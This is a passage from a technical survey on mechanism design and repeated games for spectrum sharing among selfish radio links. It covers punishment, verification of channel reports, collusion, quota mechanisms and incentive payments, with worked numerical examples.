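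Even when nobody cheats, false alarms make permanent punishment lose about three-quarters of the benefit of cooperating, while the short punishment loses about an eighth. The short punishment has to last five slots here instead of three, because false alarms make cooperation less valuable, so deviants have less to lose.

### New reports in every slot

Wu considers the checks of Etkin and colleagues too complex to use when channels change quickly. Wu's own protocol has the links report their gains in every slot and allows the gains to change independently between slots. It gives each slot either to the link with the strongest signal or to the one whose signal is strongest relative to its own average.

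A false report in this scheme affects only one slot, but the link can misreport again in the next. Punish-and-forgive doesn't prevent this, because the detectors only register transmissions out of turn, and a link that wins a slot by lying transmits in its turn. Wu deals with false reports separately, through payments and records of how often each link wins.

Letting only one link transmit at a time is also wasteful when links barely interfere. Wu simulated two identical links whose average signal was about 32 times the noise. Taking turns was better than transmitting together only if the average cross gain was more than about 15 percent of the direct gain. Below that level, the links have no reason to take turns, so they don't need to exchange reports. With strong interference, the benefit of taking turns grew as more links joined.

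### Alternatives to punishing everyone

Even a short punishment wastes bandwidth if it follows a false alarm. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) avoids this waste by punishing links with fewer future turns to transmit. The links transmit one at a time while a local server measures the total interference and broadcasts a distress signal if it seems too high. After a distress signal, the links that should have been silent can expect fewer turns, and the link whose turn it was can expect more. The links never all transmit at once, so a false alarm moves turns from some links to others without reducing the total.

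In simulations, this policy beat punish-and-forgive at every level of measurement error that Xiao and van der Schaar tried, even though they gave punish-and-forgive its best punishment length each time. The policy fails when interference is weak, because a link can then gain too much by transmitting out of turn. It still needs an initial exchange of information, so it replaces the punishment but not the verification of reports.

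Players can also wait for more evidence before punishing. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who agree to choose among their actions at random in fixed proportions. The others see each action but not the proportions behind it, so a single action is weak evidence of a deviation. The players therefore run a statistical test on the record of past actions and switch to permanent punishment only when the test rejects the agreed proportions.

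Capitaine and colleagues offer two versions. The first updates the evidence after every round and keeps the probability of ever punishing honest players below a chosen limit, however long the game lasts. But it deters only players who deviate in the same way throughout. The second tests each block of rounds separately, which deters any pattern of deviation and keeps the threat of punishment credible at every point in the game. But it has no overall limit on the probability of false punishment, because each new block brings another chance of a false alarm.

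A temporary or permanent punishment can also fail because the links agree to call it off. Both would benefit from resuming cooperation, and a link that expects this has less reason to avoid cheating. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies this problem for a sender who repeatedly reports private information to a receiver. It assumes that both players' strategies become known after each round, so it does not address the difficulty of detecting lies. Radio links might make the threat more credible by building the punishment into their devices, but owners can alter software-controlled radios.

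### Sharing without exchanging reports

If the links can't verify one another's reports, they may have to do without them. *Competition in Wireless Systems via Bayesian Interference Games* studies links that can either spread their power evenly over the whole band or put it all into one channel. It finds that when two links know only the gains at their own receivers, the only symmetric equilibrium is for both to spread their power. An established user can also benefit when a newcomer doesn't know the gains. In a version where the newcomer repeatedly decides whether to enter the owner's band, the owner can deter it by threatening to spread power over the whole band. A newcomer that knew the gains would realise that the owner does better by sharing once the newcomer has entered.

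*Competitive Spectrum Management with Incomplete Information* (2010) gives a more hopeful result, an approximate equilibrium in which the links split the band under some channel conditions and spread their power under others. No link can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Each link needs to know only the current ratio of interference to signal at its own receiver, so it doesn't have to report any current measurement that it could falsify. The two results are compatible if the links have agreed beforehand who uses which part of the band, since a symmetric equilibrium rules out such an agreement.

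## When the agents who check may also lie

A transmitter that sends a test message also judges the answer, so the other links must rely on its report of the result. If A announces that B failed, B may have overclaimed, but A may also have sent the test too weakly or lied about the answer. A checker can also frame an honest receiver in the multiple-pilots check. In the earlier example, receiver 1 truthfully reports gains of 0.5 and 2, the secret powers are 3 and 7, and the receiver announces 15.5. If transmitter 2 then claims that its power was 5 instead of 3, the expected total becomes 16.5 and the receiver appears to have lied.

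In both cases the links know that someone lied but not who. That is enough to trigger full-spread. A false accusation gives a link no new influence under that rule, since any link can already end cooperation by spreading its own power. Identifying the liar matters when the punishment is meant to spare the honest links.

### Two histories that look the same

Suppose a third, identical link joins the two in the symmetric example with power 100. Links A, B and C then each use a third of the band and get a rate of 2.74. A server that assigns the frequencies, but can't measure channels, removes any link that C finds guilty of lying, and the other two then get 3.83 each. A says that B failed its test, and B says that the test was too weak. This could have happened in two ways:

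- B overclaimed, A reported the failure truthfully, and B is denying it.
- B was honest, and A invented the failure.

C hears the same accusation and the same denial in both cases, so it has to respond in the same way.

| C's response | Rate of A | Rate of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe A | 3.83 | 0 | A gains by accusing falsely |
| Believe B | 0 | 3.83 | B can overclaim safely, because A won't dare to report it |
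| Make all three links spread their power | 1.57 | 1.57 | Neither gains, but C also drops to 1.57 |

C isn't neutral either, because it gets 3.83 whichever of the two it condemns.

C could break the tie if it also heard the test message. It knows how strongly A's signals normally reach it, so it could tell whether A sent the test at the agreed power. If it could also decode the message, it could compare the contents with B's answer.

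Without such evidence, there may be no response that deters both lies. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, gives an example in which a player has two neighbours, who each get 1 per round under the agreement. Either neighbour can cheat by choosing its action at random, and the middle player's payoff then fluctuates in the same way whichever of them did it. The middle player has two possible actions, and each punishes one neighbour but rewards the other. If it rewards the first neighbour in a fraction d of rounds, cheating would bring that neighbour 4d on average and the second 4(1 − d). These add up to 4, so at least one neighbour can get 2 or more by cheating and pretending that the other did it.

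### Punishing both the accuser and the accused

In Laclau's model, each player's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours in a network. Players see their own payoffs but not one another's actions, and they can make announcements that everyone hears. Suppose four players stand in a line, 1–2–3–4. Player 2 announces that player 1 cheated, and player 1 denies it. Players 3 and 4 can't tell who is lying, because player 1's actions affect only player 2.

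Laclau's solution is to punish both suspects. Player 2 takes the action that hurts player 1 most, while players 1 and 3 do the same to player 2. This is possible because no player is a neighbour of both suspects, so nobody has to choose which one to hurt. A false accusation and a denied offence then lead to the same punishment, and players gain from neither.

Players 1 and 2 are both punished even when the announcements show that only player 2 cheated. Otherwise, player 2 might prefer one of the two punishments and lie to get it.

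When a suspect has more than one neighbour, the players can usually identify the culprit. Each player announces which players it believes are innocent, and anyone named by at least two players is cleared. A player who cheated is also expected to confess in the next round. If a witness then blames the wrong player, the confession and the wrongly accused player's denial outweigh the witness's accusation. This assumes that only one player deviates at a time, so the original cheat tells the truth while the witness lies. The cheat is punished with or without a confession, but Laclau shows that a small bonus afterwards can make confessing strictly better.

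Under a folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Laclau proves a folk theorem for this model, assuming that any change in a player's action changes its neighbours' payoffs. The theorem holds for all such payoffs if and only if no two players have the same neighbours, not counting each other. The three links fail this condition because they all interfere with one another. They can still punish A and B together because spreading power over the whole band happens to hurt both.

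### Evidence that points to one agent

The links wouldn't have to punish both suspects if the evidence pointed more strongly to one. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) examines firms that agree to tell one another about security breaches but may conceal them. A monitor assesses each firm's honesty, sometimes wrongly. The illustrative figures below compare a separate warning for each firm with a single alarm for the whole group.

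| What the firms do | Single alarm | Warning about A | Warning about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Only A conceals | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Only B conceals | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The single alarm, like Wu's listening detector, detects concealment but can't identify who is responsible. The separate warnings can also identify the responsible firm, because each firm's deviation changes the probabilities differently. The formal condition, called pairwise full rank, requires the probability distributions for the three rows to be linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted combination of the others. Firms can then shift future benefits from the firm that likely deviated to the other, which wastes less than punishing both.

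Firms without an outside monitor can pool their own impressions. Naghizadeh and Liu apply a theorem by the economists Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima that requires at least three players, because the evidence that distinguishes between two suspects has to come from a third player. The players report honestly because no player's report affects its own payoff.

The three links could use this idea by giving B's third of the band to C whenever A accuses B. A would then get 2.74 whatever it said. But A would have no reason to tell the truth either, and C could pay it to accuse B.

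### Two independent routes

So far, everyone could hear every announcement. When agents hear only their neighbours, news of a deviation has to pass through agents who may suppress it or make it up. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who can observe and message only their neighbours. A folk theorem holds for every set of payoffs that leaves enough room to reward and punish players separately if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that removing any one agent leaves the rest connected. Benso credits the "only if" part to earlier work by Jérôme Renault and Tristan Tomala.

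The line of four players satisfies Laclau's condition but not this one, because player 2 controls all news about player 1. In a 2-connected network of three or more agents, any two agents lie on a common ring, so news can travel between them either way around it.

Suppose A, B, C, D and E form a ring in that order, and A deviates. Only its neighbours, B and E, see this. Benso's protocol then works as follows.

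1. In every period, each agent sends its neighbours a message and a new random number, called an authentication key. The message is empty if the agent has nothing to report.
2. B and E report A's name and the time of the deviation in every period, with a new key each time.
3. An agent that catches a neighbour lying sends out the key that the neighbour used with the lie. If it hasn't caught a lie, it sends a random number instead. Other agents pass these numbers on.
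4. After a block of seven periods, C decides whether to believe B. It does so if B sent the same report at least four times and C had not received the key from the first of those reports through D by the time of the fourth. D checks E's reports in the same way.
5. Agents who believe the report repeat it in the next block. After two blocks, everyone should know that A deviated. They punish A for a fixed time and then reward those who carried out the punishment.

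If the longest ring has n agents, there are n − 3 blocks of 2n − 3 periods each, and an agent needs n − 1 matching reports. Informing everyone takes up to 1 + (n − 3)(2n − 3) periods, which is 15 for five agents and 120 for ten.

The reward in the last step could tempt B to accuse A falsely. But A hears B's key along with the accusation and sends the key out. E and D pass it on, and it reaches C by the time of B's fourth report, so C rejects the accusation. D and E couldn't discredit B on their own because they don't hear B's key and would have to guess it.

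Liars could also try to stop a true report. B could fail to send it, or A could release B's key to make B look dishonest. Benso calculates that blocking the news on one side of the ring takes at least four lies in a block, so blocking both sides takes eight. A block has seven periods, with at most one liar in each, so the news should reach at least one new agent.

This calculation treats the agent who can discredit B and the agent who can discredit E as different, so it seems to overlook the first block, where both are A, the deviant. A can release both keys in the same period, so four lies appear to be enough to block both sides. E could prevent this by refusing to pass on B's key, because E saw A deviate and knows that B's report is true.

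The theorem also assumes that messages are free, although every agent sends one in every period even when nothing is wrong. It further assumes that all of a deviant's neighbours see what it did. In a 2-connected network of at least three agents, every deviant has at least two neighbours who can act as witnesses, but a failed test message may have only one witness.

*On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks* (2025) gives the number of independent routes needed when connections change over time and up to f agents may behave arbitrarily. Without authenticated messages, there must be more than 2f routes, so that unaltered copies outnumber altered ones. With authenticated messages, more than f is enough, because the receiver can verify a single unaltered copy. Two liars therefore require at least five routes without authentication and three with it. Benso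 conjectures that a similar extension would work for several simultaneous deviants, but leaves coalitions for future research.

Benso allows agents to send both private and public messages. *Robust communication on networks* (2020), which describes a related protocol with keys and two separate paths, shows that reliable communication is impossible on some networks if agents can send only private messages, and on others if they can send only public ones.

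### Signed evidence and rewards for reporting

A digital signature lets anyone verify who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Hirvonen and Ranjbaran (2026), in *Designing Local Distributed Mechanisms*, use this idea for agents who run an auction among themselves, for example to decide which of them may transmit when neighbours can't transmit at the same time. They assume that an agent who receives proof that a particular agent broke the rules can report it for a payment, and that the offender then pays a penalty large enough to make the offence unprofitable. They also assume nobody can forge such proof, for instance because messages are signed. Otherwise, paying for reports would encourage false accusations.

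Signatures prove what an agent said, but not what it measured or received. If B signs one report for A and a contradictory one for C, the signed reports show that B lied. But if B signs a wrong answer to A's test message, the signature doesn't show whether B's channel was too weak or A sent the test badly.

Hirvonen and Ranjbaran accept that some lies remain undetectable under these assumptions. An agent can lie about its private information, or tell different lies to agents who can't compare its messages. Suppose an auction ranks agents by the value they place on a slot, divided by their number of neighbours. An agent with a value of 6 and three neighbours should score 2. It can tell each neighbour that it has no other neighbours, which raises its score to 6 and can lower the price it pays. If its neighbours are connected only through that agent, they can't contradict it.

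A broad class of rules that depend on relayed information provably can't make honesty an equilibrium, because an agent can tell each neighbour a different false story about the rest of the network. The proof assumes that some agent has only one neighbour, or has neighbours who can reach one another only through that agent. A 2-connected network of at least three agents has no such agent, so neighbours can compare stories by a longer route, though this takes time.

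One auction avoids relayed information when choosing winners, because each agent compares its bid only with its neighbours' bids. To break ties, two neighbours each choose random bits and combine them, so neither can control the result. The auction's prices discourage agents from lying about how much they value a slot.

### When agents collude

The published analysis of the radio protocol covers only one deviating agent, so we have to infer the effects of collusion from how each check works.

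The multiple-pilots check weakens quickly when pilot powers leak. In the example, receiver 1 wants to report a gain of 1 from transmitter 2 instead of 0.5. If transmitter 2 reveals its power, 3, the receiver adds 1.5 to the measured 15.5 and announces 17, which passes. The receiver can also work out that transmitter 3's power is 7, so it could falsify both gains freely.

A larger network with at least two honest transmitters gives more protection. The receiver can still report any gain from its accomplice, but it can be sure of passing only if it multiplies all the honest transmitters' gains by the same factor. The accomplice doesn't have to leak its power beforehand. If receiver 1 announces the true total of 15.5 after reporting gains of 1 and 2, transmitter 2 can make the numbers agree by claiming that its power was 1.5. Requiring transmitters to commit to their powers in advance would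 prevent this, but the accomplice could still leak its power.

| Check | What an accomplice can do | What may still expose the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Test messages | Reveal the message or falsely report a pass | Triangulation |
| Multiple pilots | Reveal its power or misstate it afterwards | Honest transmitters' gains that don't share a common factor |
| Triangulation | Report gains that support a false position | Gains involving enough honest devices |
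| Rate detection | Report a false data rate | An honest listener with good enough reception |

Links that vouch for each other's data rates can raise their own rates at a third link's expense. Suppose the rule divides the band so that all three links should reach the same rate, and A and B both report direct gains of 0.1 when the true value is 1. Based on these reports, A and B each get about 39.5 percent of the band, and every link should reach 1.86. With their true gains, A and B can reach 3.16, compared with 2.74 if everyone is honest. Rate detection should hold them to 1.86, but each can falsely confirm that the other is staying at that rate.

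C's receiver could decode A's traffic only up to a rate of about 2.37, so C would notice that it couldn't decode the signal. But B would claim that A's rate was 1.86, and an outsider couldn't tell whether A and B were colluding or C was accusing them falsely. C also has little reason to start a punishment, because it gets 1.86 under the rigged division and only 1.57 if all three links spread their power.

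A large enough coalition could cause triangulation to flag an honest link as false, because the honest link's measurements don't fit if most of the reported gains support a false map.

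## Statistical tests on many reports, and payments in place of tests

Radio channels peak now and then, so a link that claims an unusually strong channel in one time slot may well be honest, but one that claims a peak in half of all slots is probably lying. In Wu's protocol, the links report their gains in every slot, and the other links can test each link's long record of reports even if they can't check any single one.

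### Counting how often each link wins

The test applies when each link reports its normalised gain (its current gain divided by its long-run average) and the link with the highest report gets the slot. Wu assumes that every link's normalised gain follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, independently of the other links and of earlier slots. Each of K honest links then wins 1/K of the slots in the long run, even if some have much weaker channels than others. If a link's share exceeds 1/K + ε, where ε is a tolerance agreed in advance, the others mark it as a cheater and punish it.

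With four links, an honest link should win 25 percent of the slots. A link that inflates every report by 20 percent wins about 30 percent, and one that doubles every report wins about 46 percent. With K links, one that exaggerates just enough to stay within the tolerance can raise its share by at most ε above the fair share of 1/K, which is a relative gain of at most Kε.

The tolerance can't be too small, because honest links sometimes win more than their share by luck. Over n slots, the typical error in a link's share is √((1/K)(1 − 1/K)/n). For four links, that is 4.3 percentage points over 100 slots and 0.43 points over 10,000.

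| Slots counted | Tolerance | Most slots a link may win | Chance of flagging a given honest link | Most a careful liar can gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 30 | 10.4% | 20% more slots |
| 100 | 13 points | 38 | 0.14% | 52% more slots |
| 10,000 | 5 points | 3,000 | Practically zero | 20% more slots |
| 10,000 | 1.3 points | 2,630 | 0.14% | 5.2% more slots |

The test is weak when the record covers only 100 slots. A tolerance of 5 points flags at least one of the four honest links about 40 percent of the time, and a tolerance wide enough to avoid these false alarms lets a liar win 50 percent more slots. Wu therefore shrinks the tolerance in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of slots. The false alarm rate then stays the same as the record grows, while the liar's possible gain approaches zero.

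That holds for a single count after n slots. If the links check after every slot and never stop, chance will eventually push every honest link over a tolerance that shrinks this fast. It has to shrink a little more slowly to keep the overall risk small.

Wu's simulations don't include this test, and the figures above depend on the assumptions about the channels. If each channel stays the same for ten slots at a time, 100 slots contain only ten independent draws, and the limit of 38 flags an honest link 22 percent of the time instead of 0.14 percent. Honest links can also win unequal shares of the slots if their channels vary in different ways. An honest link with a perfectly steady channel wins 63 percent of the slots against one that fades as Wu assumes.

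### Quotas on the reports themselves

A link can also cheat without winning too often. Suppose one of four links claims an enormous gain whenever its channel is in the best quarter of its range, and zero otherwise. It wins a quarter of the slots, so counting wins doesn't expose it. But it never loses a good slot to a rival with a better channel, as an honest link sometimes would. If the average signal is about 32 times the noise, cheating raises the link's data rate by about 5.5 percent and lowers each honest link's by about 4 percent.

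The others would catch this link if they looked at the reports themselves, since a quarter of the reports are absurdly high and the rest are zero. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) turns this idea into a general method, now called a quota mechanism. It works when a planner makes many similar decisions and knows how often each type should occur. Each agent has to report every type exactly that often. The planner then applies its usual rule as if the reports were true.

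One of their examples is a vote between two people who may each care weakly or strongly about the outcome. In a single vote, both would always claim to care strongly. If they vote on 100 separate issues and each has to claim strong feelings on exactly half of them, falsely claiming strong feelings on one issue uses up a claim that would have been worth more on another.

The same reasoning applies to links. Suppose a link has a normalised gain of 1 in one slot and 2 in another. Against three honest rivals, a report of 1 wins about 25 percent of the time and a report of 2 about 65 percent. At the signal level above, the link's expected data over the two slots is 5.15 units if it reports honestly and 4.77 if it swaps the reports. Swapping doesn't change the expected number of wins, but more of them come when the link's channel is poor.

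Zhang and colleagues point out that no link can gain slots by misreporting under round-robin scheduling, because the links take turns regardless of their channels. In the four-link case, a quota on the reports gives each link a quarter of the slots, as round-robin does, but lets it use them when its channel is better. With honest reports, each link's data rate is about 35 percent higher than under round-robin.

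Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that reporting as honestly as the quota allows is an equilibrium if the planner's rule is efficient, meaning no other rule would make some agents better off without hurting others. As the number of decisions grows, the outcomes approach those the planner would choose if it knew every type. An agent that reports this way gets close to its intended payoff whatever the others do, so every equilibrium gives the agents nearly the payoffs the planner intended.

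### When honest agents have to lie

Real cases rarely match the quota exactly, so even honest agents must sometimes misreport. If a link has to report a strong channel in exactly 25 of 100 slots, it will have to lie in about 3.5 of them on average. With 10,000 slots and the same 25% quota, it will have to lie in about 35, a tenth of the earlier proportion. Jackson and Sonnenschein find that, in general, the proportion of forced lies falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of reports.

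An agent may prefer to tell more lies than the quota requires. Suppose a link has gains of 2, 3 and 3 in three slots, but the quota requires one report each of 1, 2 and 3. The link could meet the quota with one lie, by reporting one of the 3s as 1. It does better to report 1, 2 and 3 in that order, which takes two lies but gives its weakest slot the lowest report. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023), in *Quota Mechanisms*, call this a cascade of lies. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) had assumed a tighter limit on the number of lies than their proof supports. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosen the limit and show that the proportion of lies still approaches zero as the number of decisions grows.

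Ball and Kattwinkel also calculate how well quotas work when the number of decisions is limited. If a doctor has to prescribe each of three medicines a fixed number of times among 200 patients, on average at most 10 percent of the patients get the wrong one. No other method without payments can offer a better guarantee. In special cases, the loss can shrink faster as the number of decisions grows. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined version of quotas for a buyer and a seller in which the loss falls exponentially with the number of deals.

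When the decisions come one after another, an agent that has used up its reports of one type can't make that report again until the block ends. A link that has already reported a strong channel 25 times must then report a weak one, however good its channel is. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for sequential decisions requires agents to care almost as much about late decisions as about early ones.

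### What the planner has to know

The planner has to know the distribution of types before it can set the quota. Kavitha and colleagues consider a base station that knows how often each phone's channel should be in each state. It compares these frequencies with each phone's reports. Among the phones whose reports match, it serves the one that reports the strongest channel, and if none match, it serves nobody. A phone can still overclaim in some slots, but only if it underclaims in others.

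They suggest that the base station could predict the statistics from a phone's location with a simulator of local radio conditions. If both directions of the connection share one frequency, the base station could instead measure the signals the phone sends. Either way, it has to update the prediction as the phone moves. If somebody carries a phone from a basement to a window, its honest reports will no longer match the old statistics. Small errors do limited damage, though. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if a doctor has many patients and the quota for one of the three medicines is a percentage point too low, fewer than 2 percent of patients get the wrong medicine.

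The agents' types must also be independent, and each agent's payoff may depend only on its own type. Independence matters partly because collusion can break it. Suppose three links, A, B and C, each report a strong or weak channel equally often, the strongest report wins the slot, and ties are broken at random. If all three are honest, each wins a third of the slots. If A and B coordinate so that exactly one of them reports a strong channel in every slot, C's share falls to a quarter, even though A and B each make the right number of strong reports. To prevent this, Jackson and Sonnenschein also test the joint reports of each group of agents and replace suspicious ones with random reports.

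Quotas can't enforce some sharing rules. One example is the earlier rule that divides the band so that two links with power 100 reach equal rates. If link 1's direct gain is 1 in half of the rounds and 0.1 in the other half, link 1 can report 0.1 when the gain is 1 and 1 when it is 0.1, and the frequencies of its reports will still be exactly right.

| True gain of link 1 | Rate with an honest report | Rate with swapped reports |
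|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 4.87 |
| 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.20 |
| Average | 3.26 | 3.53 |

The agent gains from the swap because a strong link makes better use of extra bandwidth, while the rule gives the extra bandwidth to the weak one. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that quotas work in the long run exactly when no agent can gain by reshuffling its reports in this way, a condition called cyclical monotonicity. If a rule fails this condition, payments don't help either.

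Their result concerns planners that have only the reports. A planner that can also measure data rates could still use the equal-rates rule. Rate detection would limit link 1 to 2.69 whenever it claimed a gain of 0.1, so its average with swapped reports would fall to about 2.44.

### When the past predicts the next report

Radio channels and many other private measurements change slowly, so an agent's last report helps predict its next one. *Efficiency in Games with Markovian Private Information* (Escobar and Toikka, 2013) shows how a rival can exploit this without breaking its quota.

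In their example, two firms report their costs in every period, and the firm that reports the lower cost sells one item at a fixed price. To add some numbers, let the price be 10. Firm 1's cost is 2 or 6 and firm 2's is 4 or 8, and each cost has a 90 percent chance of staying the same from one period to the next. Each firm has to report each of its two costs half the time.

If both firms are honest, firm 2 sells only when its cost is 4 and firm 1's is 6, which happens in a quarter of periods and gives firm 2 an average profit of 1.5. Now suppose firm 2 ignores its real cost and reports 4 whenever firm 1 reported 6 in the previous period, and 8 otherwise. It still reports each cost half the time. But when firm 2 reports 4, firm 1's cost is usually still 6, so firm 2 sells in 45 percent of periods. Its real cost is 8 in half of those periods, but its average profit still rises to 1.8. In the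 radio case, a link would do the same by claiming a strong channel whenever its rival had just reported a weak one.

Escobar and Toikka solve this by testing conditional frequencies. To test one firm, the planner groups the periods by both firms' previous reports and the other firm's current report, then checks how often the tested firm makes each report within each group. When firm 1 last reported 6, firm 2 last reported 8, and firm 1 now reports 6 again, an honest firm 2 would report 4 about 10 percent of the time. The lying firm reports 4 every time, so it soon fails the test.

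Once a firm fails the test, the planner ignores its messages and generates random ones from the firm's known cost distribution. A false alarm therefore does little harm to the other firm, which faces the same distribution of reports as it would if its rival were honest.

The test also has to protect honest firms from being framed. If the planner only checked whether the two firms' reports were independent, a liar could make an honest rival fail by copying its reports. Escobar and Toikka prove that, with a suitable tolerance, an honest firm passes their test in every period with a probability as close to 1 as the planner likes, whatever the other firm does. Their test deals with the problem of repeated checking in Wu's test, but it needs more data because each group of periods has to be large enough to test separately. The planner also has to know how likely each cost is to change.

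### Making honesty the most profitable report

Counting wins does not help detect lying when each slot goes to the link with the strongest absolute signal, because a link near its own transmitter may honestly win most of the time. For this rule, Wu uses payments that remove the reason to lie. The links then need neither a record of past reports nor a threshold for false alarms, but they never find out who lied.

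Let x_i be the signal strength that link i reports. Let Φ_i(x_i) be the total data rate that all the other links can expect in that slot, given this report and assuming that they are honest. A higher report lowers Φ_i because link i is more likely to take the slot. Each link receives the transfer

t_i = Φ_i(x_i) − (sum of Φ_j(x_j) over the other links j)/(K − 1),

and pays if the result is negative.

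Link i does best by reporting honestly. The second term depends only on the others' reports, so link i cannot influence it. The rest of its payoff is its own expected rate plus Φ_i, which together equal the expected total rate of all the links. The sharing rule maximizes this total when it has the true values. A false report, whether too high or too low, can only give the slot to a weaker link, which lowers the total and therefore link i's own payoff.

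The transfers also add up to zero because, for each link j, its own transfer includes Φ_j and each of the other K − 1 transfers subtracts Φ_j/(K − 1).

Wu simulated three links with true values of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 and found that each link's expected payoff was highest when it reported its true value. The table shows the transfers calculated for that case, assuming that the average signal is 32 times the noise and one unit of data rate is worth one unit of money. The last column shows a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each agent for the loss that its presence causes the others.

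| True value | Rate if the link gets the slot | Transfer under Wu's rule | VCG payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.77 | Receives 1.19 | None |
| 0.8 | 4.72 | Pays 0.07 | None |
| 1.1 | 5.16 | Pays 1.12 | Pays 4.72 |

The strongest link gets the slot under both schemes. If the weakest link reported 1.1 instead of 0.4, its payoff would be 0.27 lower on average, because it would lose more from the smaller transfer than it would gain from winning more slots. The strongest link would lose about 0.20 by reporting 0.4.

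VCG payments give a stronger guarantee, because honesty is best for each link whatever the others report. Wu's rule requires each link to expect the others to be honest, and the links need to know how everyone's signals vary to calculate Φ. But the VCG payment has to go to somebody outside the group, or the links could gain by influencing who receives it. In this setting, the payment would take most of the slot's value. Wu argues that charging users goes against the purpose of an unlicensed band and would make them less willing to use it.

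### Paying relays

The same two schemes appear in research on relays. *Truthful Mechanisms for Secure Communication in Wireless Cooperative System* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) studies a sender that chooses relays while an eavesdropper listens. Each relay reports two channels, one from itself to the destination and one from itself to the eavesdropper. The sender wants a high secrecy rate, which is the rate the destination can receive minus the eavesdropper's rate, and pays the chosen relays in proportion to it.

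Without further payments, every relay does best to exaggerate as much as possible, since a higher claim improves its chance of being chosen and carries no penalty. Suppose three relays have true secrecy rates of 5, 4 and 2, and the sender chooses one relay and pays it one unit of money per unit of its true rate. The weakest relay can claim 6, be chosen and earn 2. Under VCG it would also have to pay 5, the value of the relay it displaced, and would lose 3 overall. The relay with a rate of 5 can report honestly, be chosen, pay 4 and keep 1.

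Deng and colleagues prefer a balanced scheme of the same form as Wu's, named AGV after the economists Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet. They reject methods that detect liars through their reputations, because each device would have to run monitoring software, exchange extra messages and observe the others for a long time. In their simulations, relays earned most by reporting truthfully under both schemes, and in most cases the sender did best with a single relay.

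Kavitha and colleagues propose a charge that does depend on detection. After each transmission, the base station compares the phone's report with the throughput it observed. If the difference exceeds a small threshold, the phone pays a penalty proportional to the square of the difference and large enough to make the lie unprofitable. They acknowledge that the base station may be unable to measure the error in a single transmission, even afterwards.

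### Objections to payments

Payments must be in something the agents value. In *Truth-Telling Mechanism for Secure Two-Way Relay Communications with Energy-Harvesting Revenue*, Khandaker, Wong and Zheng (2017) argue that virtual money gives relays too little reason to take part. They propose rewarding the chosen relays with energy, which they collect from the senders' radio signals.

That gives a relay a reason to understate its channel instead, so that it avoids being chosen and collects energy without doing any work. Khandaker and colleagues reply that a relay doesn't know how low its report must be to avoid selection, and that only chosen relays are guaranteed a useful amount of energy. The first reply is weak, because a relay that reports a channel strength near zero is very unlikely to be chosen. The scheme therefore depends on unchosen relays getting little energy.

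Balanced payments also attract agents that want only the money. Under Wu's rule, links with weak signals are compensated for leaving the slot to others. In the three-link example, a device with nothing to send could report zero in every slot and collect about 1.47 per slot on average, compared with a benefit of about 1.87 for an ordinary honest link. Wu avoids this problem by assuming that every link always has data to send. In an open band, somebody would have to keep such devices out.

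Payments also need enforcement. Wu's balanced transfers need no outside recipient, but a link can refuse to pay what it owes, and an unlicensed band has no authority to collect the money. The other links could respond with punish-and-forgive. This should be easier to apply to unpaid debts than to false reports, because everyone can calculate what each link owes from the public reports and see whether it has paid.

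Links that interact for a long time may not need real money. Ball and Kattwinkel cite research showing that an artificial currency, worthless outside the system, can approximate the effect of real payments, with errors that depend on how long the interaction lasts. A quota works similarly, because an agent that uses a strong claim on one slot has one fewer left for the others. This removes the need for a bank, but someone still has to set the quotas correctly.

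## What the checks cost in messages, time and energy

Etkin and colleagues' protocol checks every pair of links, so its overhead grows roughly with the square of the number of links. They don't add up the messages, but the totals can be calculated from the protocol's steps.

| What the links send | With M links | 2 links | 10 links | 50 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | M | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Reported gains | M² | 4 | 100 | 2,500 |
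| Test messages | M(M − 1) | 2 | 90 | 2,450 |
| Answers to the tests | M(M − 1) | 2 | 90 | 2,450 |
| Pilots at secret powers | M(M − 1) | 2 | 90 | 2,450 |
| Announced totals | M | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Revealed powers | M(M − 1) | 2 | 90 | 2,450 |
| All transmissions, if each link reports its gains in one message | 4M² − M | 14 | 390 | 9,950 |

The last three kinds of message are for the multiple-pilots check, which is useless with two links. Skipping it in that case reduces the number of messages from 14 to eight.

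A transmitter can't send one test to every receiver, because each test has to match the receiver's claimed gain. If gains were rounded to a few levels, receivers that claimed the same level could share a test. But they would have to hide their answers from one another, or a liar could copy an honest receiver's.

Triangulation adds computation but no messages. Rate detection adds only a few short reports, but somebody has to spend time decoding another link's traffic.

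### Time and energy

The tests also take time, because the other transmitters have to stay silent during each one. Suppose each message lasts one millisecond, except for the secret-power pilots, which last ten milliseconds so that receivers can collect 10,000 samples in a band one megahertz wide. The transmitters send these pilots simultaneously, so ten links need ten pilot periods. The verification stage takes 0.4 seconds for ten links and 8 seconds for 50. It would take longer in practice, because receivers send their answers with a low-rate code, which is more reliable but slower.

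If each device's radio uses 15 milliwatts whenever it is on, which is plausible for a small low-power chip, a device that stays on throughout the ten-link stage uses 6 millijoules. A coin battery that holds about 2,400 joules could power 400,000 such stages, but running one every minute would empty it in about nine months, even if the device did nothing else. With 50 links, the battery would last two weeks.

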